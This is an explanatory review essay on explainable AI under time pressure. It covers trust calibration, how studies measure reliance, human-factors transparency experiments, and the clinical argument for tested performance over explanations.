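# Explainable AI under time pressure: trust calibration and usability in human-AI decisions

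## What trust calibration means and why time matters

Explainable AI is the field of research and design that tries to show people why an AI system gave a particular output. Many of its methods support decisions that people make with an AI's advice. For example, a doctor in a crowded emergency department might open the record of a 74-year-old man with a fever and a cough. An AI system recommends admitting him for pneumonia, and a panel beside the recommendation lists low oxygen, fast breathing, and a shadow on the chest X-ray as reasons. The panel should help her judge whether to follow the advice or overrule it, but she has to read it while other patients wait.

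Her shortage of time is common. The qualitative study *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* reports that triage nurses, who sort arriving patients by urgency, have 3 to 5 minutes to combine complaints, vital signs and medical history. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies of such systems in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*. They argue that whether a model is explainable in principle matters little to an emergency physician compared with whether she can appraise its output, and justify trusting or overriding it, "in the seconds available during a resuscitation". Vehicle operators and fraud analysts face a similar problem.

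Advice can help even under these conditions. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed an AI aid for treating injured patients and tested it in an online experiment with 35 medical providers from six health systems. The providers were more likely to decide correctly with AI information and recommendations than with no AI support. Whether giving reasons for a recommendation adds anything is a separate question. To answer it, researchers need to know when a person should follow the advice.

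### Trust, reliance and calibration

The idea of calibrated trust long predates current AI and comes from research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, drew that research together. It starts from failures caused by too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

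Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the agent's advice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still lack the time to engage it. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time constraints, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision. A hurried doctor may follow advice she doubts because checking it would take too long.

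Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. If an AI is right in 80% of cases, a user who expects 95% overtrusts it and a user who expects 50% distrusts it. Lee and See added two properties. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how closely that trust is tied to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. Both matter to the doctor, who may know that the AI is right in 80% of cases but have no idea whether it is right about this patient. Her trust therefore has to be calibrated both overall and case by case. A confidence score, the AI's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right in a given case, can help with case-by-case calibration.

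Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, is one common source of overreliance. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". That distinction still separates good evaluations of explanations from poor ones.

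Time was part of this research from the beginning. Lee and See noted that designers must fit the amount of supporting information to the time available for a decision. They also described experiments in which people who monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks missed failures, but people whose only task was monitoring caught almost all of them. Researchers repeated the multitasking experiment with experienced pilots and rare faults and got the same result, so limited attention reduces checking even among experts.

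Time pressure is a deadline, queue or timer that leaves people less time than they would otherwise take. It can directly change how much they rely on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology, participants gave AI advice an average weight of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. The increase is modest, comes from a small sample, and does not by itself show worse calibration, because relying more on advice helps when the advice is right.

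People also judge these displays by their usability. *Usability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, gives the international definition, which is how far particular users can reach particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a particular context of use. ISO (2018), the body behind that definition, describes usability as an outcome of use. A display that works well at a quiet desk can therefore be unusable beside a resuscitation bed.

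### What an explanation can look like

An explanation is information about why an AI gave its advice, shown alongside that advice. Human-factors researchers use the related term "transparency" for displays that show an aid's reasoning and predicted results. The main kinds of explanation look quite different on screen. The table gives an invented example of each for the patient with suspected pneumonia.

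| Kind | What the doctor would see |
|---|---|
| Heatmap | The chest X-ray with the lower right lung in red, marking the region that most affected the output |
| Ranked factors | Oxygen saturation 89%, breathing rate 31 a minute, age 74, in order of influence |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier patients with comparable readings, and what happened to each |
| Counterfactual | "With an oxygen saturation of 95%, the recommendation would be discharge" |
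| Rule | "Age 65 or over and breathing rate 30 or more: admit" |
| Written rationale | Two or three sentences that argue for admission from the X-ray and vital signs |
| Reasoning trace | The intermediate steps that a language model wrote out before its answer, perhaps hundreds of words, including alternatives such as heart failure |

Explanations differ in how long they take to read, from a glance to minutes, and in how closely they match what the model computed. Doctors already use simple scores such as CURB-65, which rates the severity of pneumonia from a few clinical variables. Saleem and colleagues point out that a doctor can do that arithmetic in her head, retrace every step from patient to recommendation, and see when a patient falls outside the score's assumptions. She can check a rule in the same way if it is the model itself rather than an approximation of it.

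A ranked list of factors usually offers less. SHAP and LIME, two common methods for producing one, approximate a complex model's behaviour around a single prediction. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* applies SHAP to a model that predicts at triage which patients will need a hospital bed. The list shows the doctor which inputs moved the prediction and in which direction, but not how the model combined them. Different methods can also produce different lists for the same model.

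A written rationale can be even further from the model's workings. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), an experiment on spotting fake reviews, used ChatGPT to explain in under 50 words why a review was genuine or deceptive. The prompt supplied the verdict, so ChatGPT could presumably have written an equally fluent case for a wrong one. Saleem and colleagues describe this danger, warning that plausible explanations can increase a clinician's confidence without making her decisions more correct.

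### How studies measure reliance

In most experiments, participants work through cases whose answers the researchers know, with advice from an AI that is wrong in some of them, and the researchers record what each person decides. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject. A study needs both, because a display that makes people suspicious of all advice lowers overreliance but raises underreliance. Two other common measures, the agreement rate and the switch rate, do not distinguish right advice from wrong. The agreement rate is how often the final decision matches the advice, and the switch rate is how often people abandon their first answer when the AI disagrees.

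Even the overreliance rate has a flaw. Suppose the doctor had already decided, wrongly, to send the patient home, and the AI gave the same wrong advice. The standard count treats this as overreliance although the AI changed nothing. Many researchers therefore ask participants to answer once before the advice appears and again afterwards. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) built two measures on this two-step procedure:

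- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person changed to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

If a participant's first answer is wrong in ten cases where the AI is right, and she corrects six of them, she scores 0.6 on relative AI reliance. If her first answer is right in five cases where the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer in four, she scores 0.8 on relative self-reliance.

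Using both scores can show a trade-off that a single score would hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar past cases raised relative AI reliance, meaning that people accepted more good advice, by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with lists of features alone. They also lowered relative self-reliance, meaning that people resisted less bad advice, by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. The ranges are wide, so the size of each effect is uncertain, but the effects are in opposite directions.

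The two-step procedure may itself alter the behaviour under study. Requiring an answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) compared it with showing the advice at once. Their 298 participants judged whether university students would graduate or drop out, with a simulated AI that was wrong in 4 of 15 cases. Those who answered first accepted more of the wrong advice and took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes against 13.8 for those who saw the advice at once. An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that the same procedure reduced overreliance. Results from one workflow may not carry over to the other, which matters because doctors in a hurry seldom record an opinion before seeing the advice.

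Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, needs a comparison. In Spillner and colleagues' study, two-step participants were right in 67% of cases before they saw the AI's advice. Final accuracy across the whole study was 73%, the same as the AI's. The advice helped participants, but the result falls short of complementarity, which requires a person and an AI together to do better than either alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a stricter standard, comparing people's decisions with the best that anyone could make by combining the information in the human's and the AI's predictions.

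Researchers measure decision time by logging how long people take per case or for the whole task, and they usually measure workload by asking participants to rate the mental demand. Both measures are less common than one might hope. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with behavioural data. Sixteen reported accuracy, but only five asked about mental demand. Twenty relied on novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers doing tasks online, who don't face the time pressure of a clinician with patients waiting.

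### Why a higher trust rating is not better calibration

Trust questionnaires are inexpensive and popular, but a higher average rating alone doesn't show that an explanation succeeded. If users already expect too much of a system, more trust makes their calibration worse. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies. They excluded any that only compared trust with and without an explanation, reasoning that nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing how capable the system is.

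Ratings are also a poor guide to what people do. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between reported trust and agreement with the AI was 0.25, so differences in trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a higher correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI and how often they followed it, but that still leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, described in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026), participants' trust ratings fell after they saw the AI make errors, but their reliance fell by less.

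Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust. Wischnewski and colleagues observe that people may delegate to a machine just to reduce their workload. That motive is bound to grow under time pressure, which is a good reason to count right and wrong advice separately and leave attitude aside.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, a user who rejects wrong advice gets the case right. The table compares the same user without an explanation and with each of two explanations. All figures are invented, and the fractions are averages over many sets of 100 cases.

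| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% (72 of 80) | 70% (14 of 20) | 72 + 6 = 78 |
| Persuasive explanation | 96% (76.8 of 80) | 85% (17 of 20) | 76.8 + 3 = 79.8 |
| Discriminating explanation | 92% (73.6 of 80) | 40% (8 of 20) | 73.6 + 12 = 85.6 |

The persuasive explanation raises accuracy by 1.8 cases, but the user now accepts 17 pieces of wrong advice instead of 14. She has also become worse at telling good advice from bad. The gap between her acceptance rates for right and wrong advice has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 11. Her score improved only because she accepts more advice of both kinds, and most of this AI's advice is right. The explanation would look beneficial if researchers reported only accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues make the general point that an intervention can raise accuracy solely by making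 people follow more recommendations. If the user had accepted all the advice without reading it, she would have scored 80, slightly better than with the explanation and in far less time.

With the discriminating explanation, the gap widens to 52 points. Accuracy reaches 85.6%, higher than the AI's alone. Of the 7.6 extra correct decisions, 6 come from catching wrong advice and 1.6 from accepting more right advice.

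Schoeffer and colleagues also showed that a user's overall acceptance rate only loosely determines how many of her decisions are correct. The user without an explanation accepts 86 pieces of advice in 100. By their formula, someone who accepts that many from an AI with 80% accuracy could make between 66 and 94 correct decisions, depending on which ones she accepts. Someone who accepts fewer than 60 cannot match the AI's accuracy, no matter which ones she accepts.

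Some errors also do more harm than others. With the persuasive explanation, the user rejects right advice about five fewer times but accepts wrong advice three more times. In an emergency department, the net effect is harmful if those three errors mean she sends home patients with pneumonia.

### Three positions

Researchers disagree about which of these two patterns explanations tend to produce when people are short of time, and therefore about whether to show explanations at all. Some argue that well-designed explanations calibrate trust because reasons let users notice when the advice does not fit the case, without necessarily slowing them down. Critics answer that tested performance and a simple display of the advice help hurried users more than reasons they have no time to judge. Others argue that an explanation is worth showing only when it reduces the time and mental effort needed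 to check whether the advice is right.

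## The case that explanations calibrate trust without slowing people down

The argument that explanations help hurried users comes mainly from human-factors engineers, who design displays for pilots, ships' officers and control-room crews. They worry about machines whose workings the operator cannot see. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. In two fatal crashes the sensor was faulty. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual, and the pilots had no way to work out what it was doing or why.

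An operator who can see a decision aid's reasoning can check its premises against what she knows. Suppose an aid recommends admitting a patient with pneumonia and cites an oxygen saturation of 89%, but the doctor remembers that the sensor was loose on the patient's finger. She can question the advice at once. If the screen showed only "admit", she would need some other reason to doubt the advice, and would then have to search the record for the fault.

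The same display might also save time, because whoever is responsible for a decision has to understand the situation anyway. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reason that operators who can read information from a display need to hold less of it in memory, but they acknowledge that extra information takes effort to process. The argument therefore works only if reading the display is easier than reconstructing the reasoning without it.

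### The transparency model and its three levels

Many designers of these displays follow the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which US Army researchers introduced in 2014. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The model applies this idea to the aid. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* sets out its three levels, and the table's right-hand column gives an invented example.

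| Level | What the display shows | For the patient with suspected pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aid's current actions and plans | "Admit" |
| 2 | Its reasoning | Low oxygen, fast breathing and a shadow on the X-ray |
| 3 | The outcomes it expects, often with their uncertainty | The patient's likely course if admitted, and how sure the forecast is |

Researchers usually make the levels cumulative, so a level 3 display also includes levels 1 and 2. Heatmaps and ranked factors supply only level 2.

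The model's developers report that operators performed better as agents became more transparent. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments and found weak or inconsistent effects on workload and situation awareness. Designers had also put similar information at different levels in different displays, which makes it hard to tell which level helps. The reviewers concluded that it was premature to treat the model as validated.

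### The uninhabited-vehicle task

Much of the evidence comes from a task in which people manage uninhabited vehicles with advice from an automated aid. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* describes an early version, in which an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run several experiments with a similar task.

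Their participants choose which of two vehicles to send to a search area. The better choice depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, each with a percentage weight that changes from mission to mission. A map shows conditions such as thunderstorms, which matter only if they lie on a vehicle's route. An aid called the Recommender does the calculation and proposes one vehicle as Plan A. The participant accepts it or chooses Plan B.

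The Recommender makes mistakes either by leaving out a relevant condition or by miscalculating the effect of one. For example, a storm might add 14 minutes to a vehicle's journey. The fullest display has a bar for travel time, with a storm symbol above it and the number of minutes the Recommender added. If the symbol is missing, or the number is 10, the participant can see the mistake by glancing from the bar to the map. A sparser display shows only the final score, so she has to redo the sum to discover that the score is wrong.

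Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, compared these two displays with 193 students and local residents. Participants with the fuller display took an average of 13.5 seconds to reach a correct decision, compared with 18.0 seconds for the others, and rated their workload at 53 out of 100 instead of 58. They also responded correctly to 94% of right recommendations, compared with 88% for the others. To be scored as correct, a participant had to accept the right plan and also judge whether the information behind it was accurate, so some of the improvement may lie in that second judgement.

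The fuller display also kept people from dismissing a mediocre aid. When the advice was right, participants using the sparser display responded correctly less often with a 65% reliable Recommender than with a 90% reliable one. With the fuller display, the Recommender's reliability made no significant difference. Participants could judge each recommendation on its merits instead of relying on the aid's record, as case-by-case calibration requires.

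The display did much less to help people catch wrong advice. Participants using the 90% reliable Recommender rejected 65% of wrong recommendations with the fuller display and 67% with the sparser one. The mistakes were visible, yet people accepted about a third of them. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people look less closely at the reasoning of an aid that is usually right. They did not track eye movements, so they could not tell whether participants had failed to look or to understand.

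Participants were also under little time pressure, with up to 60 seconds for each mission. Other experiments with the task have imposed tighter deadlines or given feedback on trust, and Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) added confidence scores in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*.

### Letting people choose how much to see

If people neglect reasons that are always on the screen, they might pay more attention to reasons they have asked for. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, in two experiments with 73 and 88 undergraduates. Each participant completed 50 missions with a sparse display, 50 with a full one, and 50 with a choice between the two. The sparse display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave to travel time, fuel and detectability. The full display added its comparison of the vehicles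 and the arithmetic behind it. The Recommender was right on 80% of missions.

In the experiment with 73 students, participants previewed each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then chose either a full or a sparse display. They chose the full display on 39% of missions. They rated those missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the missions where they chose the sparse display. Higher stakes did not significantly affect their choice, although mistakes on high-risk missions cost them more of their bonus.

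The other experiment had no preview, and participants could open the full display at any point in a 30-second mission. They opened it on 43% of missions, which brings the average across both experiments to 41%. About a fifth of all participants never chose it, and about a tenth chose it every time. The full display appeared without delay and added little clutter, so Tatasciore and colleagues think people avoided it mainly because reading it took effort.

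When participants could choose which display to use, they were no faster and no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones than when the researchers assigned either display. In the experiment with the preview, they also rated their workload higher when they had to choose. They may have opened the full display too rarely, but the data cannot show whether they did, because they mostly opened it on harder missions, where they were more likely to make mistakes anyway.

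Assigning participants the full display also helped less than the researchers expected. It did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either experiment, although it did speed up correct decisions in the one without a preview. Their earlier studies had found clear benefits, so they pooled the results of six experiments with the task, including these two. Across all six, a fixed full display made people more accurate and faster, lowered their workload, and raised their ratings of trust and usability. Accuracy improved because participants accepted correct advice more often. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the Recommender.

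It may seem odd that people could become both more accurate and more biased. The explanation lies in signal detection theory, which measures the two separately:

- **Sensitivity:** d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- **Bias:** c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right advice that a person accepts, F is the share of wrong advice she accepts, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means she distinguishes right from wrong advice better, and a more negative c means she leans further towards agreeing. Suppose she accepts 34% of wrong advice with either display, but the full display raises her acceptance of right advice from 88% to 94%. Her d′ rises from 1.59 to 1.97, and her c moves from −0.38 to −0.57. The full display therefore improves her discrimination and increases her bias towards agreeing, while she still catches 66% of the wrong advice.

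An explanation that helps people accept more correct advice is better than one that simply persuades them, which would make them accept more wrong advice too. How much it helps depends on which mistakes matter. An analyst who wastes hours second-guessing sound fraud alerts would benefit, but a doctor who mainly fears being misled by a bad recommendation would gain little.

Transparency may still help people catch errors. Each student in the adaptable-transparency experiments saw only about ten wrong recommendations per display, so the researchers measured error-catching much less precisely than acceptance of correct advice. The wider literature is more favourable. In their review, van de Merwe and colleagues cite three experiments in which people who saw more of an aid's reasoning accepted more correct proposals and also rejected more wrong ones.

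### When people stop checking

A faster decision is not always better informed. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) gave participants in a vehicle task advice from an automated aid, which they could check with a calculator for a financial penalty. The researchers also varied how much money was at stake in each decision. When the stakes were high, participants used the calculator more and rejected more wrong advice.

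Participants with the more transparent display verified less and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions. Their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues consider this a benefit, since people reached decisions of similar quality with less time and checking. That is reasonable if the display gave them the same information as the calculator. But a screen full of reasoning can also make advice look as if someone has already checked it, and the average results fit that explanation too. If that happened here, participants gave up a precaution on the decisions where a mistake would have done the most harm.

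In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the information on the display from the recommendation. Extra information made people faster and lowered their workload, but it improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation. The researchers had expected information to help most when people decided without a recommendation. Participants seemed to examine the information more closely when they had no recommendation. Together with the pooled analysis, this suggests that the full display helps people mainly by reassuring them about sound advice.

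### What happened with trained operators

The students in these experiments had watched about 40 minutes of training videos and practised on 20 missions. An experienced operator might use the same display differently, but few studies have tested experts. Of the 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, 12 used non-experts and only four used people with relevant experience. In two of those four, the experts were car drivers.

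The most impressive results come from nuclear power. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale control-room simulator. In two of them, automation operated individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and protection systems. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component and added messages describing the automation's actions. With these displays, crews responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations in the plant's behaviour, achieved more of their goals and found the task less complex. Their situation awareness improved only in the experiment where messages explained why equipment had failed as well as reporting the failure.

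The result did not hold in the remaining experiment, where an agent carried out a whole procedure, a cold start-up of the plant, while the crew supervised. Separate displays listed the agent's past, current and coming actions. Transparency did not improve situation awareness, workload or goal achievement, and crews with the extra displays noticed fewer deviations and verified less information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to watch the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away. The agent's larger role and the position of the displays changed together, so the experiment cannot show which caused the poorer results. Designers of AI systems often put explanations in a separate panel, so they should still worry that it might distract users.

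Transparency improved navigators' understanding but took time in an experiment by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*. In the experiment, 34 nautical navigators interpreted the decisions of an autonomous collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. The displays were unusually well suited to their users; the researchers had first observed and interviewed 11 navigators, then refined the designs in workshops with five, according to the doctoral thesis behind the study, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*.

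Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. It also offset the effect of complex traffic on how well they understood the system's reasoning. But when the display showed that reasoning, they took longer to comprehend what the system had decided and planned to do. The extra reading evidently did not feel burdensome, so workload ratings cannot replace measurements of time. The researchers advise care in time-critical uses. A navigator who sees a ship several miles off may have time to read the reasons, but a doctor in a resuscitation room may not.

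Transparency had worse results for military pilots. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) asked 24 qualified US Army aviators to handle several simulated flight tasks at once, with automation that could take over part of the work when their workload changed. Displays that showed the automation's state and rationale increased the pilots' workload. With opaque displays, the pilots better understood the situation and better anticipated what would happen next. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with transparency on demand or in selected phases of flight. Tatasciore and colleagues tested a similar on-demand approach and found no gain in accuracy over a fixed display.

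The pilots and the start-up crews had to watch other things besides the automation, while the students only had to judge the Recommender's advice. That may be why a fuller display saved time for the students but not for the professionals. The crews who did benefit saw the information next to the relevant component, where they were probably already looking. Work in an emergency department is more like the pilots' task than the students'.

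### From simulator displays to machine-learning explanations

The Recommender follows a known formula, and its full display shows the calculation that produced the advice. The map contains everything a participant needs to check that calculation. The researchers also warned participants about the kinds of mistakes to expect and gave them feedback after every mission.

A doctor with a ranked list of factors has few of these advantages. She can check that the oxygen saturation is 89%, but the list may only approximate the model's reasoning, and she has no agreed formula for how much weight the model should have given that reading. The model might also be wrong because it was trained on too few patients like this one, and no missing symbol would reveal that. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish systems that are transparent by design from opaque ones that need an explanation afterwards. The vehicle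 displays support the case for transparent systems much more directly than the case for explaining opaque ones.

*How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) describes an experiment with a real machine-learning model that predicted the condition of hydraulic parts. Twenty-four chemical engineering students judged whether a part needed replacing. They saw a graph of the most influential features, a set of decision rules, or both. The experiment found no evidence that showing the model's rationale improved reliance, trust, performance or workload. A sample of 24 could easily miss a modest benefit, but the researchers had also adjusted the model to make it easier to understand, which most users of commercial systems can't count on.

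In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi also combined ten comparable studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. She had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias. Her result is compatible with the favourable pooled analysis by Tatasciore and colleagues, whose experiments all came from one research group and used one task and similar displays. A display can evidently help when designers build it around a calculation the user can check. The evidence that this benefit carries over to other systems is much weaker.

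Designers can show people a model's inputs even when the model is opaque. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which an AI proposed mission routes and the display showed the information it had used to generate them. Seeing this information made participants less prone to overreliance, as human-factors engineers would predict, and the team performed better when the AI was unreliable, but participants' workload also rose.

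## The case for tested performance and simple displays instead of explanations

Unlike the vehicle aid, most medical AI uses calculations that a doctor could not follow at the bedside. Critics doubt that explanations of such systems help anyone judge an individual recommendation. They would instead give the doctor the recommendation, evidence that the tool works for patients like hers, and a warning about where it fails.

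In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called current approaches to explainable AI in health care a "false hope". Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) describe their argument, though they disagree with it, in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general. They reject relying on explanations for individual patients, because users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense and fall back on intuition.

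The philosopher Alex John London had reached a similar position in 2019 by comparing AI with other medical interventions. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes the assumption behind it as "accuracy trumps explainability". If doctors accept some opaque treatments on good evidence, they should judge AI by the same standard to be consistent.

### Explanations that do not match the model

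An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed. Methods such as SHAP and LIME simplify a complex model, so they leave things out. Suppose the pneumonia model had learned to recognise X-rays from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to leave their beds. That would help it predict who needs admission, but it would be a bad reason to admit a man who had a portable X-ray only because the main room was busy. An explanation that listed only his oxygen and breathing would hide the model's use of the machine type.

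Cinà and colleagues concede that heatmaps have another weakness. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a doctor who sees a highlighted region cannot know whether the model has recognised the same thing she has. A red patch over the lower right lung might mark the pneumonia or something irrelevant in the same place. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, reports that explanation methods in that field are unstable, inconsistent and poorly validated in clinics, and that many add uncertainty of their own.

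Users may not notice any of this. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises a 2021 critique by Babic and colleagues, who used the term "ersatz understanding" for users' false impression that they understand the model because they have seen an after-the-fact rationale.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) extends the criticism to the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. Because this text reads like an argument, readers may believe that the system has understood the case and justified its answer, even if the written steps do not account for the answer. The paper recommends limiting such text in high-stakes settings until someone shows that it is faithful, is useful and helps people reject wrong outputs.

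### Plausible reasons and hurried readers

Better methods might make explanations faithful, but a faithful explanation of a wrong answer can still convince people that the answer is right. Critics cite experiments in which explanations made people more likely to follow advice, whether or not the advice was right. In a 2020 talk, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi gave a reason to expect this in emergency and intensive care. She argued that people overtrust AI when they believe it can do something they cannot, or when they expect it to reduce a risk, and that both are common in those settings.

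Medical knowledge does not necessarily protect readers from unfaithful explanations. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), an experiment with doctors and students, doctors tended to trust explanations that agreed with their medical knowledge. Students, the laypeople in this setting, tended to attend more to faithfulness, although their results were not always statistically significant. Checking a faithful explanation against medical knowledge is sensible because a strange reason points to a fault in the model. If the explanation is unfaithful, the check shows only whether the explanation method produces reasons that sound medical.

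The more accurate an AI is, the stronger the evidence an explanation must provide to justify overruling its advice. If an AI is right in 80% of cases, the odds are four to one in favour of its advice before a doctor reads the explanation. In a yes-or-no decision where both kinds of error do equal harm, she should overrule the advice only if the explanation makes it more likely wrong than right. To do that, the explanation must show her something more than four times as common with wrong advice as with right advice. The general threshold is p/(1 − p), where p is the AI's accuracy, so it is 19 for an AI that is right in 95% of cases. An explanation that looks equally sensible whether the advice is right or wrong has a ratio of one and cannot justify overruling the advice.

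The threshold changes when one error does more harm than the other. If sending home a patient with pneumonia does twice as much harm as an unnecessary admission, the doctor needs a ratio above two, instead of four, to overrule advice to discharge. Explanations are then easier to justify for recommendations that do more harm when wrong, provided they give any information about whether the recommendation is right.

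A busy doctor may also have no attention to spare for weighing an AI's reasons. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human review of medical AI to cursory approval. An unread explanation could make this worse if it lets a hospital assume that someone has checked the advice.

### The comparison with drugs

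Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* recounts London's argument that good clinical studies justify such treatments by showing that they produce a particular effect in a specified group of patients. The same kind of study could show that using an AI system improves patients' outcomes, even if nobody can say why the system gave a particular answer.

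Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the persuasive theory that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually disproved this, but only after many women had undergone more damaging surgery than they needed. A doctor who accepts an AI's advice because its reasons sound right is relying on similar evidence.

If AI tools were held strictly to the standard for drugs, developers would have to specify the decisions and patients each tool is suitable for, as a drug's label does, and test it on data from several places. They would then have to compare it with existing care in a trial that measures patient outcomes, and keep auditing it afterwards. Many existing tools would not meet that standard, so the case for tested performance does not justify installing an opaque model just because it scored well on old records.

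The display could then be short. For the patient with suspected pneumonia, a made-up display might read: "Admit. Tested in adults at six hospitals; right in 80% of cases. Not tested in patients with weakened immune systems." The doctor could read it in a few seconds and could learn everything except the recommendation, "Admit", before her shift. This approach suits hurried users mainly because specialists do most of the checking earlier, when they have time. *To explain or not to explain?*, a 2022 paper on clinical decision support, presents a related argument that health professionals would rather use information from a trustworthy source effectively than fully understand how it was produced.

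Ghassemi would still keep explanations for audits, where specialists look for flaws and biases in the model. She argues that doctors at the bedside need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, perhaps because of the population its training data came from.

### What raises clinicians' trust

Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to evaluate 16 scenarios involving clinical AI. The scenarios varied in accuracy, the timing of the intervention, the patient's prognosis, explainability, the familiarity of the interface, agreement among colleagues, supervision and personalisation. A statistical model estimated how strongly each feature affected trust.

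| Feature of the scenario | Effect on trust (coefficient) |
|---|---|
| Familiar interface | 0.71 |
| Agreement among the team | 0.64 |
| Explainability | 0.63 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.10 |

The result worries people who favour tested performance because a developer can add an explanation to a model without making it more accurate. If clinicians respond as they did in this study, they will trust the model more although it is no more reliable, and their calibration will worsen if they already trusted it enough. A familiar interface could have the same effect. Agreement among colleagues may be more informative if they have seen the tool succeed and fail. The critics' remedy of printing an accuracy figure on the screen also looks weak here, since it might barely affect trust.

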